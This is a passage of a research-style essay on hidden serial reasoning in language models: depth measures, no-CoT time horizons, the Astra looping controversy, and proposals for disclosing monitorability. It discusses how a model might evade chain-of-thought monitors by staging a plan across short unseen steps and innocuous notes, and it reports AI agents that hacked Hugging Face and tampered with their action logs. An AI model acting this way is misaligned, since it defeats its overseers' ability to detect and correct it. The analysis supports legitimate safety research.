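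- **Use larger gates.** Two 256-bit inputs can hold all 16 numbers, so a whole run could fit into a single step. But a gate that powerful could also absorb a small learned part of the network, so the weights would have to count as inputs. A larger table would need larger gates still.
- **Weight each path by the amount of computation on it.** Long chains of trivial arithmetic would then count for little. Nobody has worked out a formula, and a careless one would make a wide model look deeper simply because it does more arithmetic at each step.

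### Depth that training could put to use

Models may leave depth unused because of how they are trained. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics exercises, and these models did use later layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the models were trained to predict only the answers, not the questions, whose wording is largely unpredictable. This change raised accuracy on longer multiplication and division problems from 36% to 63% in one model with shared layers, and from 41% to 48% in an ordinary transformer. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly failed to change how it used its depth.

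*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that training similarly affected how models used their layers on a test of reasoning about relationships. Models trained with fewer constraints used more layers to combine information and reached plausible answers earlier on easier questions.

When a model leaves some of its depth unused, its effective depth is below the architectural limit. No training can push effective depth above that limit, but a low effective depth measured today could rise with further training. If a model uses only half of its layers in sequence, better training could double the number of unseen steps it takes without changing its architectural depth.

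## Does depth predict what models can do without writing?

Researchers can measure what a leading model can do without writing, even though they cannot count the dependent steps inside it. They give it questions of varying difficulty, make it answer immediately, and find the difficulty at which it starts to fail. If depth is the limit, that difficulty should rise with the number of layers.

### Three minutes without a scratchpad

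*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, describes a June 2026 study of this kind called Think Fast. The study tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and hiding messages in text. For each benchmark, the researchers wrote prompts requiring an immediate answer and restricted the output format so that the model could not reason in writing first.

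To compare a sudoku with a coding question, they used the time each takes a person who has a calculator, pencil and paper. They had real times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after seeing examples of real ones. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's no-CoT time horizon, the value of t at which it succeeds half the time. The exponent s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If s is 0.55, the model solves 22% of tasks ten times as long as its horizon and 78% of tasks a tenth as long.

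Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon of leading models has doubled every 373 days since 2019, and would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030 if that trend continued. Models that can write out their reasoning have improved about twice as fast, with their horizon on software tasks doubling every 182 days. Ward and colleagues attribute most progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning within a forward pass.

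They also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, needed to solve it in eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens and the doubling time is 437 days. Writing 1,500 tokens allows a chain of computation 1,500 times as long as one forward pass. But GPT-5.5 solves half of such questions without writing any reasoning, so many of them cannot have needed a chain anywhere near that long.

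The three-minute figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The interval for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days. Some of the questions test factual recall, so the horizon measures more than reasoning. The figure may also be too low, because models trained to reason at length may underperform when they have to answer immediately.

Sheffield and colleagues add that nobody has a standard way to get a model's best performance in such a test. A model may perform below its ability when told to answer immediately. Fine-tuning it on similar questions might fix this, but could also teach it something new. If testers do too little to draw out its ability, they could miss a model that deliberately underperforms.

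### Layers or size?

The Think Fast researchers also tested 35 open-weight models, whose layer counts are public. Across these models, one doubling of the horizon goes with:

- 1.3 times as many layers,
- 2.1 times as many active parameters, or
- 4.2 times as many parameters in total.

Layers seem to matter most, since 30% more of them go with twice the horizon. But developers rarely add layers alone. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open models grows as about the 0.26 power of active parameters, so a model with 2.1 times the active parameters typically has

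2.1^0.26 ≈ 1.2

times the depth. Suppose that layers made no difference at all and only active parameters did. Models with twice the horizon would still tend to have about 1.2 times the layers. The fitted figure would be somewhat higher than that, because some models are deep for their size without being any better for it. The observed 1.3 is therefore close to what one would expect if layers had no effect of their own.

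The opposite assumption, that only layers matter, fits slightly worse. It implies that models with twice the horizon should have about 2.7 times the active parameters, but the observed figure is 2.1. Both calculations combine results from two sets of models, so they cannot settle the question. One of the Think Fast researchers has also said that the open-model comparison had several confounders and that the team is not very confident in the 1.3 figure.

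Existing models offer a partial check. Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B both have 28 layers, so any difference between their horizons must come from something other than depth. A better test would train pairs of models on the same text with the same number of active parameters, one deep and narrow, one shallow and wide. Small experiments of this sort have had different results for different tasks. Depth mattered far more than width for tracking shuffled objects, but accuracy on chess puzzles stopped improving at about eight layers.

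### Depth has grown more slowly than ability

Sheffield and colleagues project that depth will double every three to four years, which means growing about 1.22 times a year. Under standard scaling laws, active parameters and training data should grow in proportion, so if training compute grows fivefold a year, active parameters should grow by the square root of five, or about 2.2 times. Depth should grow as the fourth root of active parameters, or 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 times a year.

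If adding layers caused horizons to lengthen at the rate in the open-model fit, this 1.22-fold growth in layer count would multiply the horizon by about 1.7, which would explain much of the observed doubling.

However, depth does not seem to have grown that fast. Sheffield and colleagues find little increase in the depth of open models since GPT-4's 2023 release, apart from Kimi-K3. They also think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were no deeper than GPT-4. The Think Fast trend implies an eightfold rise in the horizon over the three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. By the layer fit, that rise would require 2.2 times as many layers. If OpenAI's models did not get deeper, the whole rise came from other factors, such as more knowledge, more parallel work or better use of the same layers.

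OpenAI does not publish its layer counts, so this remains a guess about the very models that set the trend.

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model but would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, also called looping. According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

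*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reactions that followed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several others worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

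Kahn also writes that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. That is wrong for a model like Astra, which loops before each token but still writes a chain of thought.

OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said that monitoring a model's reasoning could become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

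OpenAI released the model two days after the report. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is mostly because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing. In several tests, the difference mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length. It remained in a test of destructive actions and in one where a patient's stated opinion influenced the model's answers to health questions.

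When OpenAI prevented the models from reasoning in writing, Astra could do far more than earlier models, including on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. This may help explain Astra's shorter chains of thought, since it can do more reasoning without writing.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow rules such as alternating capital and small letters while they reasoned. When the chain of thought ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. This control grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture are not specifically responsible for the increase.

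That statement covers only Astra's control over its reasoning. The system card does not explain why Astra can do more without writing, although it says the two increases are correlated. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of Astra's lower monitorability.

Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether looping is related to hidden reasoning. According to a Chinese translation, 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he thinks a stronger model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less often. For comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. This is a reasonable explanation for shorter reasoning, but it does not cover tests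 in which models are not allowed to write any reasoning.

### How long is Astra's horizon?

The UK AI Security Institute measured a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra on mathematics problems, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a second attempt, which used 37 of the Think Fast benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 had done so on four. This left too few hard questions to show where Astra begins to fail, and the estimate for the 31 benchmarks with short answers depended heavily on how the researchers dealt with the problem:

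| Treatment of the data | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the results as they stand | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assume Astra fails them all | 19 minutes |
| Leave out benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly vary | 9 minutes |

The first figure is hard to believe because the fitted curve falls so slowly (s is about 0.28) that it implies Astra would get about a third of 25-hour tasks right without writing anything. The second depends on invented benchmark results. One reader objected that nothing in the data shows Astra would fail every long task, and the researchers answered that it already does badly on some short puzzles. When they varied the number and length of the invented benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

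Overall, they judge that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. A horizon of 15 to 40 minutes would be 5 to 13 times GPT-5.5's three minutes. On the earlier trend, models would not have reached half an hour until around 2030.

Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5 varied greatly from one benchmark to another:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
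| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Abstract patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| School exams, multiple choice | 81% | 89% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Many of the largest gains are on tasks that people solve in several steps, as expected if Astra can do more steps in series. But sudoku also takes people many steps, and Astra barely improved on it. Astra also handled chains of up to ten lookups, but even a perfect score on these does not require many steps in series. If the prompt contains the table, pointer doubling can follow ten links in five layers.

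The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers gave Astra a new prompt that told it to work in "immediate-recall mode" and helped it perform well without writing. They also took one answer per question from Astra and eight from the other models.

Astra's horizon varies widely between skills, which a single figure doesn't show. On the benchmarks that gave usable estimates, it ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen puzzles to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another model's actions. Astra also fails on some questions that chain several facts together, although a person who knew the facts could probably answer them within two minutes.

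Giving a model extra tokens to compute over can change its results without changing its depth. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes a smaller gain for Claude Opus 4.5, from 45% to 51% on a set of relatively easy competition problems. But Astra did worse with filler on a numerical test of strategic scheming.

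Astra cannot solve some problems unless it writes out its working. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to solve them secretly while it worked on a programming task. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected the secret work every time.

### Counting steps directly

Since human time is a poor guide to serial steps, LatentMathBench, an independent test released in September 2026, counts the steps instead. Each prompt sets a few variables to small numbers and then changes them line by line. It might begin like this:

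a = 8, b = 9, c = 2, d = 3  
b = b − d  
d = a + 1  
b = b − c

After these three lines, b is 4. The real problems can be much longer, and the model has to give the final value of one variable immediately. The test's developer checked that the models used no reasoning tokens.

The length at which Astra succeeded half the time was about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. Sol's length was therefore only about 1.75 times GPT-4's, although roughly three years separate the two models. The Think Fast trend implies about an eightfold rise in the time horizon over the same period. OpenAI's models would show this difference if they had gained knowledge and parallel ability between GPT-4 and Sol but little depth. Astra, by contrast, improved sharply on both measures.

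The developer later noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long calculation without doing every step. The original test includes division that rounds down, which makes this easier. For example, 3 divided by 8 and 5 divided by 8 both round down to 0, so the steps that produced the 3 or the 5 no longer matter.

Two new versions removed this weakness. One uses only swaps between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit. All the models did worse on these versions, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as any other model tested.

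The swaps still allow a shortcut, because a model can merge them in pairs, as it can with shuffled cups. The version with a single variable and mixed operations tests serial work better, because merging is harder when a merged step has to specify a result for every value the variable might have.

The developer also tried to test Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but Anthropic's systems blocked the requests because they appeared to break the company's rules against reverse engineering.

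### Why did Astra improve so much?

The simplest explanation is extra depth. Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models and still be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. If the layer fit holds, twice the layers would give about 6 times the horizon, and three times the layers about 18 times. The UK institute's figures imply a rise of 8.6 times, which would take about 2.3 times the layers, within that range. But the fit may mostly reflect model size. It also comes from models whose extra layers add new weights, while loops reuse existing ones, so a loop may help less than the fit suggests.

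Astra may instead make **better use of its depth**. Earlier models seem to leave much of their depth unused, so a model could take several times as many dependent steps without becoming deeper. Looping may help by giving a model a second chance to recall facts. LatentMathBench requires no facts, so this benefit would not apply there, but looping could still help because a looped model can reuse the same learned subtraction on every pass, whereas an ordinary transformer has to learn it again in each layer that uses it.

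A more worrying possibility is undisclosed recurrence across tokens, for example through a shared KV cache. Pachocki's statement does not rule this out, because it may refer only to depth per token.

LatentMathBench's developer designed the problems so that a model with a shared cache could work through them as it read. But a shared cache adds no depth when software processes a prompt's tokens in parallel, as it usually does. Astra's high score is therefore weak evidence for recurrence through a shared cache.

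Statistical shortcuts clearly explain part of the original LatentMathBench result. They are less likely to explain all of it, because Astra kept most of its lead after the developer removed the most obvious ones.

The remaining possible explanation is **training**. Astra may have seen some of the test problems, or it may have learned methods that need fewer steps. Leaked problems cannot explain everything, because Astra also did well on newly written questions that chain facts together. OpenAI attributes the results to Astra's greater intelligence, but that does not identify what changed inside the model.

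These explanations can be true together, and several experiments could help to separate them:

1. **Run Astra with fewer loops.** If extra depth is the cause, the number of steps it can manage should fall roughly in line with the loop count. OpenAI would need to fine-tune the model briefly at each setting, because a model trained with a fixed number of loops may do badly at any other number for unrelated reasons.
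2. **Test versions saved during training.** The architecture stays the same throughout reinforcement learning, so any improvement between these versions must come from training.
3. **Train an ordinary model for comparison.** It would have the same depth per token and the same training data as Astra, but no repeated layers. If it matched Astra, looping itself would not be the cause.
4. **Change one early number in a long calculation.** If Astra really follows the steps, its answer should change to the new correct value. If it relies on a statistical shortcut, its answer will often stay the same.
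5. **Compare filler in the prompt with filler that Astra writes.** In a model without recurrence across tokens, both kinds add parallel work but no serial depth. With such recurrence, each token Astra wrote would lengthen the unseen chain, so 1,000 written dots should let it complete much longer calculations than 1,000 dots in the prompt.

Outsiders can run the last two tests through OpenAI's public service if Astra follows the instruction to write only dots. The first three require access to the model's weights or its training.

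## What a depth figure can say about strategic deception

A depth limit rules out hidden scheming only if scheming takes more dependent steps than the limit allows. Engineers can calculate the limit from the architecture. But nobody has measured how many steps a realistic deception takes, so the premise that it takes many steps is supported only by argument.

### Serially loaded tasks

Sheffield and colleagues call a task "serially loaded" if it seems to require a lot of reasoning in sequence. They give three examples that would worry them:

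- starting a rogue internal deployment, in which a model runs on its developer's own computers outside the developer's control
- performing well in training in order to gain power later
- plotting to disempower humanity

They argue that a model can consider many strategies side by side, but may eventually have to choose one, develop it and revise it. Each revision depends on what went wrong with the last version, and this kind of work has no general shortcut. They acknowledge that a model can do some harm without much unseen reasoning, and only hope that many of the more worrying actions are hard to carry out that way.

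The examples probably differ in how many steps of reasoning they need. A rogue deployment probably takes a long chain, since the model has to learn how the company's systems work and change its approach when something fails. Performing well in training may take only about three inferences, such as "My developers are testing me, they will change me if they dislike what I do, so I should behave well." The model's training text may contain this reasoning many times. The scheme could last for months, but the model can repeat the same short reasoning on every task.

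The number of reasoning steps a harmful action requires also depends on whether the model's actions are monitored. Redwood Research notes that if nobody monitored them, the model could do something harmful in an obvious way that takes little reasoning. Deleting a file without alerting a reviewer who checks the logs takes more thought than just deleting it. A depth limit is therefore most useful alongside good monitoring of actions, which makes the simple schemes fail.

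### Plans built in stages

A model does not have to complete a plan in one forward pass. Suppose a plan needs N layer-steps in series, however cleverly the model works, and each pass provides L of them. The model then has to write at least

⌈N / L⌉ − 1

tokens along the way. For a plan of 3,000 layer-steps, that is 29 tokens for a 100-layer model, 14 for a 200-layer model and 3 for an 800-layer model. In a response of 10,000 tokens, even 29 tokens are only 0.3% of the text.

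The tokens a model writes between stages of unseen reasoning have to carry forward what the next stage needs, which may be difficult to do secretly. But some of that information may belong in the text anyway. A model reviewing a company's security would write down how the logging works because the job requires it, and could later use the same notes for a purpose it never states. Every note would be true and relevant, and each unseen stretch of reasoning would be short.

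Earlier in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and interfered with the records of their own actions. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* concludes from this incident that evading oversight may take less unseen reasoning than its author had thought. A model might need only one small unseen step to gain some unmonitored thinking time, and could then work out the rest of its plan in ordinary text.

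A depth figure would not show whether a model plans deception in unmonitored text, because the figure counts text as readable whether or not anyone reads it. The figure would be the same if the developer checked every word.

The incident does not show that such a move would work against an active monitor. According to Tomek Korbak, a researcher at OpenAI, the company had relied on isolating its test systems and only later began monitoring models during evaluations. One reader of the post objected that the reasoning around the opening move would expose the model to anyone watching in real time. The author replied that a model with enough control over its written reasoning could leave that part out. If so, the depth limit should be compared with the length of the opening move, which could be far shorter than the full plan.

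### Proposed limits and their units

Several people have suggested a limit for how much unseen depth is acceptable, or have offered figures that others use as that limit. The figures run from the hundreds to 100,000, but they count different things. Gemma 3 1B, for example, has 26 layers, 104 "heavy" operations, 1,954 steps by Redwood's method and 4,490 by Google DeepMind's.

In *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, Fabien Roger asks whether the first AI systems to speed up AI research dramatically will think mainly in text. To make the question precise enough to bet on, he requires that every path of more than 100,000 serial operations pass through text. He counts only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications, two per attention block and two per feed-forward block, so GPT-3's 96 layers come to 384, which he rounds to 400.

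Roger's limit equals about 250 forward passes of GPT-3. A model of that size could run through all its layers 250 times before every token and still count as having text bottlenecks. Roger was defining a term for a forecast and does not say that anything below the limit is safe.

He also compares the model with the brain, where 100,000 neuron responses in a row would take 1 minute 40 seconds if each took a millisecond. The comparison is a poor guide to what a model can do within the limit, because a single pass of GPT-5.5 solves half of tasks that take people about three minutes, probably with well under 1,000 operations in a row.

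Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, asked experts in circuit complexity how much protection a depth limit offers. He reports that they agree so far that a limit has to be very low to be of much use, and he calls a limit in the "100s" a "fake bound". This fits the theory of parallel computation, where problems that seem to need many sequential steps often need only a few dozen layers.

Irving does not give a unit. *How concerned should we be* takes him to mean layers, since existing models already exceed 100 serial operations. But circuit theorists usually count gates, and if he meant gates, every current language model is far above the range.

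**Joey Yudelson's six to eight times the layers.** Yudelson started from the finding that one doubling of the no-CoT time horizon goes with 1.3 times the layers. From a graph, he judged that leading models do seven or eight doublings better when they can write out their reasoning. Closing the gap would then take

1.3⁷ ≈ 6 to 1.3⁸ ≈ 8

times the layers. By his estimate, this would also double a model's ability to evade the monitor in SHADE-Arena, a test in which models attempt sabotage without being noticed.

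Yudelson has since said that this framing was probably wrong. The same study found that one doubling goes with 4.2 times the total parameters, so eight doublings would mean nearly 100,000 times the parameters (4.2⁸). Deeper models in the study were usually also larger, so eight times the layers may not be enough without the extra size. Loops add no parameters, and Yudelson now expects them to close only a small part of the gap.

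*How concerned should we be* guesses that a model with twice GPT-4's depth could not devise a reliable way to escape its monitors through unseen reasoning alone, but that a model with 10 or 20 times the depth might. The guess is not based on a calculation.

To compare these figures, take the earlier example of a 100-layer model with a depth of 9,300 steps by Redwood's formula. One forward pass of it is 400 heavy operations. The table uses this model in place of GPT-4 and the models Yudelson had in mind, whose layer counts are not public, and uses 300 as an example of "100s":

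| Proposal | Layers | Heavy operations | Redwood steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger: 100,000 heavy operations | 25,000 | 100,000 | 2,325,000 |
| Irving, if he means layers | 300 | 1,200 | 27,900 |
| Irving, if he means gates | 3 | 13 | 300 |
| Yudelson: 6–8 times the layers | 600–800 | 2,400–3,200 | 55,800–74,400 |
| 10–20 times GPT-4 | 1,000–2,000 | 4,000–8,000 | 93,000–186,000 |

Comparing step counts without converting them can mislead. A model ten times as deep as this one has 93,000 Redwood steps, which looks close to Roger's limit but is only 1/25 of it after conversion.

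The proposed figures still differ after conversion because they were proposed to answer different questions. Roger's figure defines a category, Irving's concerns when a limit matters in theory, and Yudelson's concerns when a model could do, without writing out its reasoning, what today's models do by writing it out. None of the three is a measurement of the depth at which deception becomes possible.

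The choice between them matters in practice. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice the 17,000 steps of the deepest open reasoning models. A model with 34,000 steps would use about 1.5% of Roger's allowance. But if Irving means layers, the same model would be in the range where he thinks a limit offers no real protection.

### What follows from a low or high figure

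A low depth figure rules out a task only if someone has shown that the task needs more steps than that. The minimum must be in the same unit as the figure, apply to the case the model faces, hold at the level of success that would be dangerous, and account for all the work the model can do in parallel. No one has shown such a minimum for any deception task. If someone did, the published figure could safely be compared with it, because any error in such figures would overstate depth.

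A current model may fail at a task because it lacks a fact, uses its layers badly or was not trained on the task, so its failure does not show that the task needs more layers. A later model of equal depth could succeed. For the same reason, a shallower model may be able to do as much unseen reasoning as a deeper one, or more.

Low depth may help a monitor even if it hasn't been proven to rule out unseen strategic deception. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasoning may be easier to interpret when there is less serial computation between one token and the next. In a long chain of reasoning, a shallow model has fewer opportunities to reach a conclusion without writing out the intermediate steps.

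A high depth figure means the architecture no longer forces the model to write out long reasoning. The model may still write it down, or may never have learned to use the extra depth. Sheffield and colleagues still expect deeper models to more easily lose the habit of writing down misaligned thoughts. Training can already discourage such thoughts from appearing, for example when penalties for bad-looking answers also affect the reasoning that precedes them. Under this pressure, a model that can reason at length internally could move the reasoning out of the text, but a model that needs the text to think can do so only to a limited extent.

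A large rise in depth is therefore a good reason to test a model more closely, but not evidence that it is scheming.

### What companies would disclose

Redwood Research wants AI companies to report their models' opaque serial depth regularly and have outsiders verify the figures. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company never releases. Reports on released models alone would come too late to show how a new design affects monitoring.

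Each company would publish its method, the greatest depth of any model in more than trivial use, and the depth of typical models that its staff use widely. Verifiers would not need to see the architecture. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough, if staff could also report false statements to the verifiers.

Depth suits this purpose because a company can calculate it before training. Ordinary post-training also doesn't change it, so a company cannot improve the figure by teaching the model to do well on a test.

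A company could still make the figure look better through a selective choice of settings. Greenblatt pointed out that OpenAI's statement about Astra's depth would be true even if the model had a dial that was set low for now. He asked three things that a single number leaves out:

- whether the company could easily run the model at much greater depth and get better results, perhaps after a little fine-tuning
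- whether the model's unseen reasoning is well above the previous trend
- whether the design makes it natural to add far more depth in the next model

Redwood's wider proposal would address part of this. Each company would publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what test results would reassure it, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also disclose roughly how much it invests in such architectures, for example as a share of its research computing power. About every six months, outside experts would review the evidence on monitorability, with access to unredacted results and the chance to run their own experiments.

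This would reveal some trade secrets, but Redwood thinks the public interest justifies it. Some reporting may already be due in Europe. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) says that the position paper by Korbak and colleagues, including Pachocki, asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the EU's code of practice turns this request into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

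### Testing ability directly

Tests without written reasoning (no-CoT tests) address the concern more directly than depth figures, because they measure what a model can do unseen rather than how many steps it has available. Redwood suggests using them alongside or instead of depth figures. A company would compare how much a new method raises a model's no-CoT score with how much it raises its overall score, both on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

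Suppose past models gained one point on questions answered without written reasoning for every two points they gained overall. If a model with a new architecture gained three points without written reasoning for the same two points overall, the architecture would probably have strengthened unseen reasoning disproportionately. Ideally, the questions would focus on dangerous abilities, such as subverting oversight, because skill at school mathematics may be a poor guide to them.

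As with time horizons, the result depends on how thoroughly the testers elicit the model's best performance. Redwood wants testers to fine-tune the model substantially on similar tasks first, but for a very different architecture, it may be unclear how much help is fair.

A company choosing between two designs also has to train at least a prototype of each before it can compare their unseen abilities.

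### Counting all the unseen computation

Depth figures and tests of single models can both miss communication among models that share internal states. Agents that read parts of one another's KV caches can exchange information without writing it out, and Redwood notes that this may add very little depth.

The total arithmetic that Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking alongside depth would reveal such a group. As a rough example, take a 100-layer model with 100 billion active parameters. It performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, or 2 × 10¹⁷ over a million tokens, leaving out attention:

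| System | Longest unseen path, in layer-steps | Unseen arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model, one million tokens | 100 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| The same model, feeding its top-layer vector back at every token | 100 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000 ordinary models sharing their caches | 100 | 2 × 10²⁰ |

The last row assumes that each layer reads only what the same layer in the other models has stored, so information still never moves down to an earlier layer. Combining 1,000 times as many tokens adds ten rounds to one sum in each layer. By Redwood's formula, depth rises 11%, from 9,300 steps to 10,300, while the computation hidden from a monitor grows a thousandfold.

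Depth detects the change in the second row and total arithmetic detects the one in the third, so neither can replace the other. Total arithmetic also rises quickly as companies build larger ordinary models, so Sheffield and colleagues would use it mainly to catch very large jumps, such as those from connecting many agents through internal states.

They would prefer companies to avoid deeply recurrent models. If that proves impossible, they would still want companies to keep groups of agents communicating in text. Building the first deeply recurrent model may take much research, but connecting many of them through their internal states could then be easy.
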